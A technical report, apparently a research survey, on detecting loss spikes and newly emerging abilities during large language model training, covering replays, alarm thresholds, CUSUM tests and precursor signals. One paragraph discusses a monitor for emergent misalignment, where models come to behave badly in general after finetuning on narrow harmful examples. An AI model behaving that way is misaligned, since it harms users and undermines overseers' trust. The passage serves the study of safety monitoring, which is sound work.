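Suppose the model's loss is 1.6 nats on web text and 0.6 on everything else. If the share of web text in the data rises from 28% to 50%, the overall loss rises from 0.88 to 1.10, although the model predicts each kind of text as well as before.

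In the real run, the K2 Team raised the share of web text when it changed the data, but these losses and shares are only an illustration.

If changes in the datasets' shares of the training data explain the shift in loss, a new ability is an unlikely cause. This check would have failed for Marin, whose software kept every dataset's share constant. The bad shuffle changed which documents the model read within a dataset, so the loss on that dataset could still change.

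Looking at individual tokens helps to identify a spike, because a few very bad predictions can account for most of it. The output logits also spread out much more than usual. At the worst prediction Chen and colleagues examined, the logits had a standard deviation of 122. Changing one token in the context reduced it to about 7, which is typical of normal steps. The average output logit swung sharply as a spike began, but did not in a matching run without spikes.

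When a model gains a new skill, the loss should fall by a moderate amount on many tokens that have something in common, such as those in the second half of repeated passages, and it should stay down. A lower learning rate would also reduce the loss on unrelated tokens. This distinction is least reliable for broad abilities, because they also help with many kinds of text.

### How far the gradient norm warns of a spike

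Gradient norms are easy to record, and engineers often treat a large one as a warning of a spike. The K2 Team tested this on its largest model by estimating, from the gradient norms of the preceding steps, the chance that a spike would begin at each step. The estimate accounted for how often and how recently the run had spiked and how long ago it had restarted.

High norms clearly signalled a spike only in the last ten steps before it. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those steps was associated with odds of a spike 1.9 times as high before the change of data and 1.8 times as high after it. High norms 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team adds that the rise comes so close to the spike that it may already be part of it.

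These odds are of limited use for predicting a spike because spikes are rare. Before the change of data, the accepted trajectory had one about every 2,500 steps. If the norm is three standard deviations above normal, the odds are 1.9³ (nearly seven) times as high, so the chance of a spike at the next step is about 1 in 370. Over the next ten steps, the chance is still only about 3%.

Marin's engineers had a more favourable view of gradient norms as a warning of spikes. Their gradient norms were usually around 0.2, and much higher ones often came before a spike. They found that unusually large updates always came before a spike. But they were looking back from the spikes, and did not report how often a large norm was not followed by one. The two accounts are compatible. The K2 Team's analysis covers only gradient norms, so it does not test Marin's stronger observation about updates.

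Marin tested whether removing the large steps would stop the spikes. The team tightened the gradient clipping and also limited or skipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but they did not stop them. Two standard deviations is also a very low threshold for calling an update unusual, since about 2% of updates would exceed it if their sizes were normally distributed.

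*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that the gradients of some layers shrank before a spike in a model with 187 million weights, so a monitor that checks only for a large total gradient norm could miss the build-up. In a smaller model, a measure of curvature along the gradient direction matched all seven spikes, but batch noise made a simpler version of the measure hard to use for prediction.

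Other measurements point more specifically to a numerical problem. OPT-175B used 16-bit weights, so its training program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep tiny gradients from rounding to zero, and reduced the factor when the gradients became too large for the format. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences coincided with this factor collapsing and the final layer's activations, the numbers it outputs, suddenly growing. Chen and colleagues studied the slow divergences in small models by recomputing the output logits in 32 bits and comparing them with the 16-bit values. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

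A collapse of the scaling factor or a growing rounding error is a good reason to suspect a fault in the arithmetic. A large gradient norm is more ambiguous, because a model might also produce one while its internal structure is changing. Normal readings don't show that a fall in the loss came from a new ability, because easier data would also lower the loss and leave the readings normal.

### Replaying the stretch

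If the cause is still unclear, the team can load a checkpoint from before the event and train through the same steps again, first with the same batches and then with different ones.

- If the event does not return with the same batches, a passing hardware fault or a chance difference in rounding becomes more likely.
- If it returns with the same batches but not with different ones, it depends on those batches, perhaps together with the state of the model. A bad shuffle belongs here.
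- If it returns with both, the cause lies in the model, its settings or its optimizer. A skill that the model was about to learn anyway would also return.

One replay of each kind is weak evidence, because spikes vary even between nearly identical runs, as the repeated failures of the largest K2-Horizon model showed. The test also needs software that can resume with the same data in the same order. According to the Google Open Source Blog, Marin's software has "deterministic restarts", which make this possible.

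The MIST team used a broader version of the test. The team saw spikes on several supercomputers with three generations of GPU, and with different tokenizers (the programs that split the input into tokens), so a faulty machine or a flaw in one tokenizer is a poor explanation. They also could not trace the spikes to particular training examples.

A team can replay the same stretch of training with one part of the system changed, as Marin did when it tried to rescue its run. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable, and the team tried three restarts from that step.

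1. It rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint. The gradients calmed down for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned.
2. It replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. The loss went wrong a little later than before, and eventually kept rising. The team had not had time to tune Muon properly, so this says little about the optimizer itself.
3. It added QK-norm to the attention layers and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The spikes disappeared and did not return in the next 80,000 steps.

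The first two failures make the optimizer an unlikely cause, and the third result suggests that the problem is in the attention layers. Raising the learning rate gradually may have helped at first, but it can't easily explain 80,000 steps without a spike.

Adding QK-norm as a fix immediately raised the loss, because the other weights had adapted to attention without it. Recovery took about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps) according to the retrospective, or about 6.5 billion (roughly 200 steps) according to the spike log. The loss then dropped below its old level while the learning rate was still low, and finally settled slightly below that level. A program with no record of the change would have registered a steep fall to a new low, much like the effect of a broad new ability. The loss was also lower at first after the Muon restart, for a similar reason.

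### Testing skills before and after

None of these checks can confirm a new ability. Confirming one requires testing the skill itself on checkpoints from before and after the event and finding a gain that lasts. A third, later checkpoint is worth testing too, because a change in scores can be temporary, as the drops in K2-Horizon's benchmark scores were.

Test scores can also move for reasons unrelated to skill. After the first attempt at its final training phase, Marin scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team found that the training data accidentally included the test questions. This lowered the score, rather than raising it as one would expect, because the model had seen the questions in a different format. The standard version puts special tags around each calculation, and the model now gave those tags such a low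 probability that it answered much worse. With a prompt that left out the tags, its score was far more reasonable.

If the team had tested only the standard format, it might have concluded that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. With only the other format, it might have mistaken partial memorization for skill. Using two formats and searching the recent training data for the test questions guards against both mistakes. Contamination may not explain all the results, since the model also did poorly on another mathematics test that the team had no reason to think was contaminated.

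### One run, several histories

Every restart or rollback adds another version of some steps to the log. Marin has two versions of step 190,000, and only one has the shift in training loss. That version comes from the first attempt at the final phase. The team discarded all 32,000 steps of that attempt, so the shift is not part of the released model's history. Marin also has at least three versions of the steps just after 80,000, which differ in optimizer state, optimizer or architecture.

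Two branches may train on different text at the same step. The training program in *Every FLOP Counts* responds to a spike by skipping the update and putting the affected data back at random into later batches. If the branches' batches differ after that, some of the difference between their losses comes from the text.

Published histories also have gaps. *K2-V2* includes an abandoned branch in its analysis only if the loss had moved well away from the clean run before the branch ended. That is reasonable for studying failures, but it leaves out branches that ended for other reasons, such as a broken machine, while the loss was still close to the clean run. A false-alarm rate per step has to include these branches, because a live monitor would have been running during them too. The OPT-175B team introduced a different bias by choosing restart points after which the activations shrank again,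 so the surviving branches were partly selected for looking healthy.

A model can also be made by combining several checkpoints. Before mid-training, the K2 Team averaged the weights of four checkpoints of its largest model, taken 1,500 steps apart, to get some of the benefit of a lower learning rate. Mid-training therefore started from a model that no single training step had produced, and any difference between that model and the last checkpoint came from the averaging.

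The simplest remedy is to record in each log entry a branch label, the checkpoint the branch started from, and the batch. A monitor can then compute its baseline from only the steps that led to the current one. After a rollback, it would compare the replayed steps with the losses before the checkpoint they started from, so the restart would no longer look like a sudden improvement.

This doesn't help when the data or the architecture changes, because the old losses are the wrong comparison. The monitor needs a new baseline, and it will probably miss any ability that appears before it has data from enough steps to build one.

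### Causes and their signatures

The last column lists the explanations that remain possible after the checks named there.

| Cause | Training loss | Fixed held-out loss | Other signs | Cannot be told apart from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spike | Sharp rise, normal again within a few steps | Usually unchanged afterwards | A few tokens with huge losses; often large norms | A brief hardware error, without a replay |
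| Wide spike or divergence | Rise lasting 100 steps or more, or for good | Rises too | Growing logits, activations or rounding error | Damage from a bad setting, if the log is incomplete |
| Restart after a fault | Gap, then repeated steps | Same as at the checkpoint | Step counter jumps back; entry in the machine log | A restart after a spike, from the step counter alone |
| New mixture of data | Sudden move to a new level | No sudden move | Shares of the sources change | A reset of the optimizer at the same step, except in the first loss after the change |
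| Poor shuffling | New level with no logged change | Steady | Shares stay the same; shift vanishes with a new order | Other changes of text within a source, without a replay in a new order |
| Lower learning rate | Faster fall | Falls too | Entry in the log; unrelated tokens improve together | A broad new ability, from the two losses alone |
| Change of architecture | Jump, then fast recovery | Jumps and recovers too | Entry in the log | A spike and its recovery, without the log |
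| Broad new ability | Lasting fall | Falls too | Related tokens improve; skill tests improve | A change of settings, without the log and skill tests |
| Narrow new ability | No visible change | Little or no visible change | Only the relevant tokens and tests improve | An uneventful stretch, unless someone tests the right skill |

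## Setting an alarm threshold and counting the false alarms

The simplest alarm on a loss curve goes off when the loss moves too far from its recent level. To set this threshold, engineers often assume that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and look up the error rate. Under these assumptions, limits three standard deviations from the mean give an average of one false alarm every 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a maker of statistics software. That would be about 1,200 false alarms over the 450,000 pre-training steps of the largest K2-Horizon model.

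A limit of five standard deviations would solve the problem if the noise were normally distributed, because such noise would exceed it only 0.13 times on average in 450,000 steps. The actual run had 154 spike episodes above that limit on its accepted trajectory, more than a thousand times as many.

### Why the normal distribution fails

Raising the limit removes few false alarms, partly because the loss has heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than the ordinary scatter would suggest. If the noise were normally distributed, raising the limit from 5 to 5.5 would remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. But the median spike episode in the first phase of the run peaked at a z of about 17, so even a limit of 17 would remove only about half of the episodes. The spikes are separate events with their own causes, rather than extremes of ordinary batch-to-batch noise. A higher limit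 also makes the alarm less sensitive to everything else.

The tables also assume that steps are independent, but the K2 spikes came in clusters. A monitor with an acceptable average alarm rate can therefore still raise more alarms in a day than its operator can handle.

A statistical test on a short sample will not reveal the problem. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, tested whether gradient norms were normally distributed while training a model with a billion weights. The test rejected a normal distribution over 135 steps early in training, but narrowly failed to reject it over 135 steps in the middle of training (p = 0.051). The second result supports their purpose, which was to scale down updates more than about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. But 135 steps contain almost no information about the events that determine a strict alarm's false-alarm rate, which happen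 once in thousands of steps.

### Precision when every abrupt change counts

If a monitor catches every real transition but also goes off at every spike episode, its precision depends on how many transitions the run contains. Nobody knows that number. The earlier estimates assumed five, and the first column below is also an assumption.

| Real transitions (assumed) | Precision with the 154 accepted episodes | Precision with the 222 erased episodes as well |
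|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 11% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | 21% |

In the last column, half of the alarms would be real only if the run contained 376 transitions. If it contained five, the monitor could raise at most five false alarms in the whole run, or one every 90,000 steps, for half of its alarms to be real. A table of the normal distribution gives a limit of about 4.2 for that rate, which is lower than the limit that produced all these alarms.

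### What each improvement costs

How much it helps to set off the alarm only when the loss falls depends on how the monitor defines a fall. A monitor that compares each loss with the few before it would still react to recoveries from spikes and to restarts, so it would go off about as often as before, but slightly later.

A better rule requires the loss to drop below its usual level, such as the median of the last 4,500 steps (1% of the run). Most recoveries only bring the loss back to that level. Even the spike at step 84,114, which lasted over 400 steps, fills less than a tenth of that window and hardly moves the median. The remaining false alarms would come from easier text, changes in settings and similar causes. There appears to be no published count of these drops in a large run, so the alarm's precision is unknown.

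Half of the first phase's spike episodes lasted four steps or fewer, so a monitor that waits for a fifth abnormal step would not flag about 41 of the 83 episodes on the accepted trajectory. If the same share of all 376 episodes were that short, and there were five real transitions, precision would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the team tended to discard the branches with the worst spikes.

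Waiting for five steps in a row does almost no harm, because a real ability should last. The greater drawback is lost sensitivity. If the loss falls by exactly the size of the limit, each step has only a 50% chance of crossing it, and five steps in a row have a 3% chance. Moving the limit closer to zero, such as to a z of −2, can compensate. With independent normal noise, five steps in a row below −2 are nearly 50 times rarer than a single step below −5. But a lasting fall would still have to be about four standard deviations, or 0.05 nats in this run, to have a 90% chance of passing the test on any given five steps.

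**Masking logged interventions.** The monitor can switch off for a set number of steps after every change in the engineers' log. Masking 250 steps after each of the 40 rollbacks, and 4,500 after the change of data, would hide about 3% of the run. If the run restarted throughout as often as it did in mid-training, about every 1,700 steps, masking 250 steps after every restart would hide roughly another 15%.

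The monitor would miss the same share of transitions if they were spread evenly, but they may be more common after a change of data, since new data is a plausible reason for a model to acquire a new ability. A mask after such a change could therefore cover some of the most interesting steps of the run.

A spike can make a monitor less sensitive long after it ends. Suppose the monitor estimates the usual loss and scatter with running averages that give the newest step a weight of 3%, the setting Kumar and colleagues preferred for gradient norms. The loss is 0.9 with a scatter of 0.012, then spikes to 5.4 for one step. The estimated scatter jumps to 0.76, more than 60 times its proper value, and stays at more than twice its proper value for about 240 steps. During that time, the monitor would miss a fall in loss that it would normally catch.

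Leaving spikes out of the average causes the opposite error by making the estimates too low and the alarm too sensitive. Kumar and colleagues compromise by replacing each extreme value with a milder one before updating the average. The K2 detector uses medians instead, so there is no need to choose between including spikes and leaving them out.

A long median lags behind the current loss. While the loss is declining, the median of the last 4,500 steps is roughly the loss of 2,250 steps ago, so an ordinary new loss tends to be slightly below it. Late in the run the difference is only about 0.0004 nats, which is too small to matter for a test of single steps but does matter for a test that adds up many small differences.

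### The cumulative-sum test

An ability that lowers the loss by one standard deviation will produce many slightly low values, with no striking value at any single step. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed to detect this pattern. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, recommends it mainly for gradual shifts.

For falls in the loss, the test keeps a running score S, which starts at zero:

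S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) − z(t) − k).

Here z(t) is the z-score defined earlier, so a low loss has a negative z and raises the score S. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, for example, the z values −1.2, −0.4, −1.6, 0.3 and −1.5 give scores of 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 0.9 and 1.9.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice gives the shortest average detection delay for a given average time between false alarms.

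The limit h controls the trade between those two quantities. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of steps before an alarm as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where b = h + 1.166 and Δ is the true fall in standard deviations minus k. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.5. After a fall of one standard deviation it is +0.5. The table assumes independent, normally distributed noise and a baseline that is exactly right.

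| Limit h | Average steps to a false alarm | False alarms in 450,000 steps | Average delay after a fall of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 940 | 480 | 10 steps |
| 8 | 19,000 | 24 | 16 steps |
| 11 | 380,000 | 1.2 | 22 steps |
| 14 | 7.7 million | 0.06 | 28 steps |

Raising h by one adds about two steps of delay but nearly triples the time between false alarms. An alarm that fires whenever a single step has a z below −5 would take about 32,000 steps on average to detect the same fall, and it would give more false alarms than the test with h = 14.

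A test that starts from zero after every restart is slow to react at first. The usual remedy is to start the score at h/2. For a two-sided test with h = 5, SigmaXL calculates that this shortens the delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4. False alarms then occur every 430 observations on average, slightly more often than without the head start.

These figures are for a large fall in loss. One standard deviation in this run is about 0.012 nats, and an ability that improves predictions by 2 nats would have to affect about one token in 170 to lower the loss that much. To detect a fall a tenth as large, k has to be 0.05. Keeping to one false alarm per run then requires an h of about 76, and the average delay grows to about 1,300 steps, or five checkpoint intervals.

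At that sensitivity, the median's small lag becomes a serious problem, because 0.0004 nats is about 0.03 standard deviations, more than half of the allowance. If the loss declined at its late-run rate throughout, that decline alone would raise the number of false alarms from one to about 20. The monitor would need to forecast the expected loss to within a few ten-thousandths of a nat.

Heavy tails also break the calculation. A single batch of very easy text with a z of −12 would push the score past 11. The monitor can prevent this by treating any z below −3 as −3, so that no step adds more than 2.5 to the score. A very large real fall would then take five steps to trigger the alarm, which is a short delay. This limit does not help if many neighbouring batches are slightly easier than usual, as with Marin's poor shuffle, because the test adds up their low losses as it would after real learning.

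### K2-Horizon's automatic loss monitor

The K2 Team ran a similar alarm on its largest model, but used it to monitor stability. According to *K2-Horizon*, every 30 minutes a program reads the last 35 minutes of losses and applies the two tests described earlier, one for sending a warning and one for rolling back the run. The table converts the tests' limits to z values, based on a usual loss of 0.89 and a scatter of 0.012.

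| Test | Window | Every loss above | Largest loss above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 steps | 0.95 (z of 5) | 0.99 (z of about 8) |
| Restart | 10 steps | 0.97 (z of about 7) | 1.2 (z of about 26) |

*K2-V2*, which describes the original design, explains why each test has two limits. The limit on every loss keeps isolated bad steps from triggering the program. The limit on the largest loss keeps it from being triggered when the loss is somewhat high but stable.

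The mild spike that reached 1.07 for one step would trigger neither test. The wide spike at step 84,114 would trigger both.

The automatic restart follows a fixed rule. If the first flagged step is t and the program saves a checkpoint every I steps, the run resumes from

I × floor(t / I),

where floor means rounding down. For step 84,114 and an interval of 250, that is step 84,000. The run actually resumed from about 2,000 steps earlier, so the team went further back than the rule requires.

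With two levels, the team can use a sensitive test where a false alarm means glancing at a message, and a strict one where it means discarding training. A monitor for new abilities could also use two levels, but it could not simply replace the upper limits with lower ones, because the loss declines during normal training and would eventually cross any fixed lower limit. If the limits moved with the baseline, the alert test would still require every loss in the window to be at least 0.06 nats below normal, which is twice the drop over the final 190,000 steps of pre-training. An ability that lowered the loss by 2 nats on each affected token would have to affect at least 3% of all tokens to set off the alert.

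The half-hour schedule would matter less than the limits, because a team could easily run the program more often. The harder problem is that the monitor's record on instability gives no estimate of how it would perform on abilities. Even for instability, the closest available figure is that 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike episode. That figure mixes automatic and manual decisions and leaves out alerts that led to nothing and restarts that went back only to the latest checkpoint.

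### Published attempts to measure the errors

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for detecting new abilities from the total training loss of a large language model. Barez and colleagues call the total loss curve the "crudest instrument" for finding transitions, and most researchers use more specific measurements. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, looks for the checkpoint at which a model's predictions for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences begin to separate. It finds this checkpoint by dividing the completed series of measurements into segments, which dates a change in hindsight but does not raise an alarm during training.

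Howe comes closest to reporting both a lead time and a false-alarm rate for a loss alarm. With a threshold of 2.077 nats, the alarm went off a median of 50 steps before the ability appeared, but in the worst run it went off 25 steps after. Howe's false-alarm rates for language models are for alarms on internal signals, and Howe reports no such rate for the loss alarm.

Two experiments from October 2026 tested alarms on a model's loss more thoroughly, though both used them to detect damage. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image models on synthetic pictures whose defining properties were known. Many of the models abruptly became worse at representing those properties while their training loss kept falling. Kakati ran CUSUM and two similar tests on the loss, and set each test's alarm threshold 10% above its highest score in runs that used a different distribution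 of shapes and showed no such decline.

The best of these loss tests caught 4 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes of 64,000 new images) of their onset. The best tests on other signals caught 9, with false alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs that did not decline. Kakati chose these combinations after seeing the results, so they would probably perform worse in a new run. In one version of the experiment, the period used to set the baseline included 7 of the 26 declines. This can happen whenever the baseline comes from the same run that is being monitored.

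Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, got much better results by measuring loss on a fixed held-out text. Wang trained a language model with 600 million weights three times from different random seeds. After 300 normal steps, each run split into one healthy branch and three branches with harmful changes. The alarm went off when the held-out loss rose more than three standard deviations above its average in the healthy branches of the other two runs. It caught all nine harmful changes within 10 to 30 steps and gave no false alarms on the three healthy branches.

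One harmful change was training on school mathematics at a high learning rate. The loss on general instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98 nats, which set off the alarm for rises, but the loss on unseen mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10 nats, so the model was learning mathematics while forgetting other things. The alarm correctly detected the damage, but neither it nor an alarm for falls in the general loss would have detected the improvement in mathematics.

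Wang also ran CUSUM in both directions on five statistics of the model's internal activations, ten tests in all. Together, the tests gave a false alarm on each of the three healthy branches, after 60, 450 and 460 steps. One reason was that healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within a run, so limits set from two runs did not fit the third. Measuring each run against its own value at the split removed only one of the three false alarms.

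The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If each of ten tests has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%. But two healthy runs are far too few to establish a 0.5% rate. In a simulation with 12 independent signals, Wang chose limits that gave no false alarms in two calibration runs, but on new data at least one of the 12 signals set off an alarm 98.5% of the time.

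A team that monitors the loss separately on 20 sources of data faces the same problem. Under the ideal conditions of the CUSUM table, it could restore the original overall false-alarm rate by raising h by 3, which would add about six steps of delay. In practice, it would first need enough uneventful runs to estimate each source's actual false-alarm rate.

### How many quiet runs are enough

Seeing no false alarms in a few runs is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the rate is r per run, the chance of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. A reasonable upper limit on the true rate is the value of r at which this chance is 5%.

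| Runs without a transition, all silent | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate per run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

Wang's three healthy branches therefore cannot rule out a false-alarm rate above 50%. Howe built 33 blocked runs, an unusually large number, but even if an alarm stayed silent in all of them, its false-alarm rate could still be 8%. In an earlier set of experiments on small models, Howe accepted only alarms with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. No alarm met that requirement on one set of arithmetic tasks, because some runs that never acquired the ability showed stronger signs of progress than runs that were about to acquire it.

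The false-alarm rate can also depend on how a study counts errors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for models that start to behave badly in general after training on narrow, harmful examples. The alarm uses internal signals, but the same counting question arises for alarms based on loss. The paper reports five false alarms, or 2.0% of the checkpoints at which the behaviour was still below the danger level. All five came in runs that later crossed that level, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. Under Howe's definition, which counts false alarms only in runs where the change never comes, the rate would be zero out of 12, and the five would count as early warnings.

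A developer training one very large model cannot repeat the run 59 times, and cannot be sure that any part of it is free of transitions. The developer can calibrate an alarm on smaller runs, but Howe found that limits fitted to one kind of task did not transfer to another. The developer can also count alarms over thousands of steps of the large run, as in the K2 spike counts. That gives a usable estimate of alarms per run, but the developer would have to investigate the alarms to learn how many were false.

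## Watching internal signals instead of total loss

An ability depends on internal machinery, such as an attention head that does a particular job, and this machinery can form before the ability shows in the model's answers. Developers can measure the machinery directly at each checkpoint, which lets them detect signs of narrow abilities that barely change the total loss. However, they must know in advance which machinery to look for.

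Howe tested this idea most thoroughly, by forecasting when a small language model will learn to copy a repeated sequence, which is the ability induction heads provide.

### Thirty runs and one precursor

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different random seeds, on an artificial language in which the next token depends only on the current one, except where an earlier passage repeats. The distance between a passage and its repetition varies, so a model can't succeed by always looking back the same number of positions, as it could in Howe's first design. Howe counted a model as able to use repetition once repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

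The precursor is the first of the two heads in the copying circuit. It attends to the token just before the current one. Howe scored how strongly the best first-layer head did this, and the alarm went off when the score reached 0.10.

Howe also built 15 runs designed to keep the circuit from forming. Ten used the same language without any repetition, and five used models with only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

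In the 30 ordinary runs, the order of the precursor's alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The loss alarm described earlier had the same correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, because the loss fell as the models learned to copy. The precursor's median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good.

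The precursor could also be used to forecast when the ability would appear. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the ability appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs. With so few runs, the interval's true coverage could still be as low as 82%.

A forecast can also be made without monitoring anything. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads form:

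updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion weights well, but it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. The best single guess for Howe's 30 runs, about step 6,525, would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. The precursor's forecasts were within 150.

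### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe then set the alarm and the interval in a public record before testing them on new models. The forecasts held up in both tests, the first with a wider model and less frequent repetition and the second with a new language of the same type.

The forecasts would have failed if Howe had changed the training speed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so in both cases the ability would have appeared long after the forecast interval ended.

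The gap did stay roughly constant as a share of the time taken to learn the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of that time, with a range from 74% to 90%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, forecasting that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. Howe tested this forecast on models with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used.

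| Test | What changed | Ability inside the interval | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Model width, frequency of repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | The language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test, using the ratio | Learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

The ratio is more robust but much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, which is four times as wide as the original interval. After an alarm at step 200,000 of a large run, it would be 50,000 steps wide, if the ratio held there at all. Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio. It is also calculated from the first step of training, which makes little sense for an ability that the model can only start to learn after the data changes partway through.

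### A language in which the precursor misleads

The precursor did not form in the blocked runs without repetition, although Howe had expected it to form there and cause false alarms. In that language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one. Attending to the previous token is useful only for copying, so the head appeared only where copying was possible.

Howe then designed a harder test, a language in which the previous token also helps predict the next one. Here the head is useful even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head had formed each time, so the measurement was correct, but it had formed for another purpose.

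The remedy was to require a second signal at the same test, a small early improvement in copying itself. This signal is unreliable alone, since it gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs in the new language, and its timing in the original 30 runs was unrelated to when the ability arrived. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where the models did learn to copy, it went off in the same order as the models learned, a median of 1,900 steps ahead.

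Ordinary text probably resembles the second language more than the first, because two words usually predict the next one better than one does. The precursors that a monitor tracks in a real model are therefore likely to serve several purposes. The combined alarm also requires a behavioural test for the ability, so it cannot be used for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Monitors that fail when the training recipe changes

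Howe found another kind of failure in earlier experiments on grokking, the sudden generalization that can come long after a model has fitted its training examples. The experiments covered 466 runs of small networks learning modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. In some runs Howe intervened, for example by holding the overall size of the weights fixed, and the interventions changed the time to generalization by up to a factor of 100.

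In ordinary runs, the size of the weights is a good indicator of when grokking will occur. A monitor that combined weight size with other measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on the digit task, about 60% of the wait before grokking. It kept false alarms low by using the context in which a signal appeared. When Howe tested it on runs with interventions, its warning time fell sharply because the interventions had changed those context measurements. Weight size alone also failed on these runs, with a median warning of zero steps.

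A simpler probe that measured only the network's learned representations still gave thousands of steps of warning after the interventions, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that resembled grokking but never grokked. Howe got the best compromise by combining that probe with a limit on weight size taken from earlier research on the mechanism, rather than one fitted to the monitoring data. The combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed conditions and missed no transitions.

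The failure matters for large runs because engineers often change the recipe partway through, as the OPT-175B, Marin and *K2-Horizon* teams did. A monitor tuned to avoid false alarms before such a change may miss a real transition after it.

### What 33 silent runs support

Howe's combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs of language models. By the earlier calculation, its actual false-alarm rate is therefore below about 9% per run, if these are a fair sample of the runs in which someone would use the alarm.

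The second language shows how much depends on that condition. Before Howe tried it, the precursor alone had given no false alarms in 16 two-layer blocked runs, which by the same calculation puts its false-alarm rate below 17%. In the second language, the rate was 100%. The outcome depended almost entirely on the type of language, so another hundred blocked runs in the first language would not have revealed the problem. Testing more ways to block an ability, and more reasons for the precursor to form, matters more than adding runs.

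A developer would also want to watch more than one ability. Suppose there are 20 alarms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If each alarm had a rate of 9%, the highest consistent with Howe's data, the combined chance would be 85%. Each alarm would need a rate of about 0.26% to bring the combined chance back down to 5%. To establish a rate that low for one ability, a developer would need nearly 1,200 blocked runs in which the alarm stayed silent.

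The alarms would probably not be independent, since a change in the data or a severe spike could disturb many internal signals at once. False alarms would then cluster in fewer runs but still average one per run (20 × 5% = 1).

That may be tolerable. If the model acquires four of the 20 abilities and the monitor catches all four, the other 16 abilities produce 0.8 false alarms on average, for a precision of about 83%. The monitor that reacted to every spike in the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model had a precision of about 3%. But nobody has shown that an internal alarm can achieve a 5% false-alarm rate on a large model.

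### A second alarm with measured errors

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) also tested an alarm on runs without a transition. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and tracked the probability each model assigned to the correct answers.

1. At each step, they record the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples and summarize the results as 19 percentiles.
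2. Over a short window of steps, they fit a linear rule to the way these 19 numbers change.
3. They measure how far the actual changes depart from the rule. This is the residual.
4. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds 10 times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row.

The test included 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Transitions caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
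|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

With the middle rule, 4 of the 10 alarms were real, a precision of 40%. Since 29% of all runs grokked, the alarm added little information. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a different set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected no transitions.

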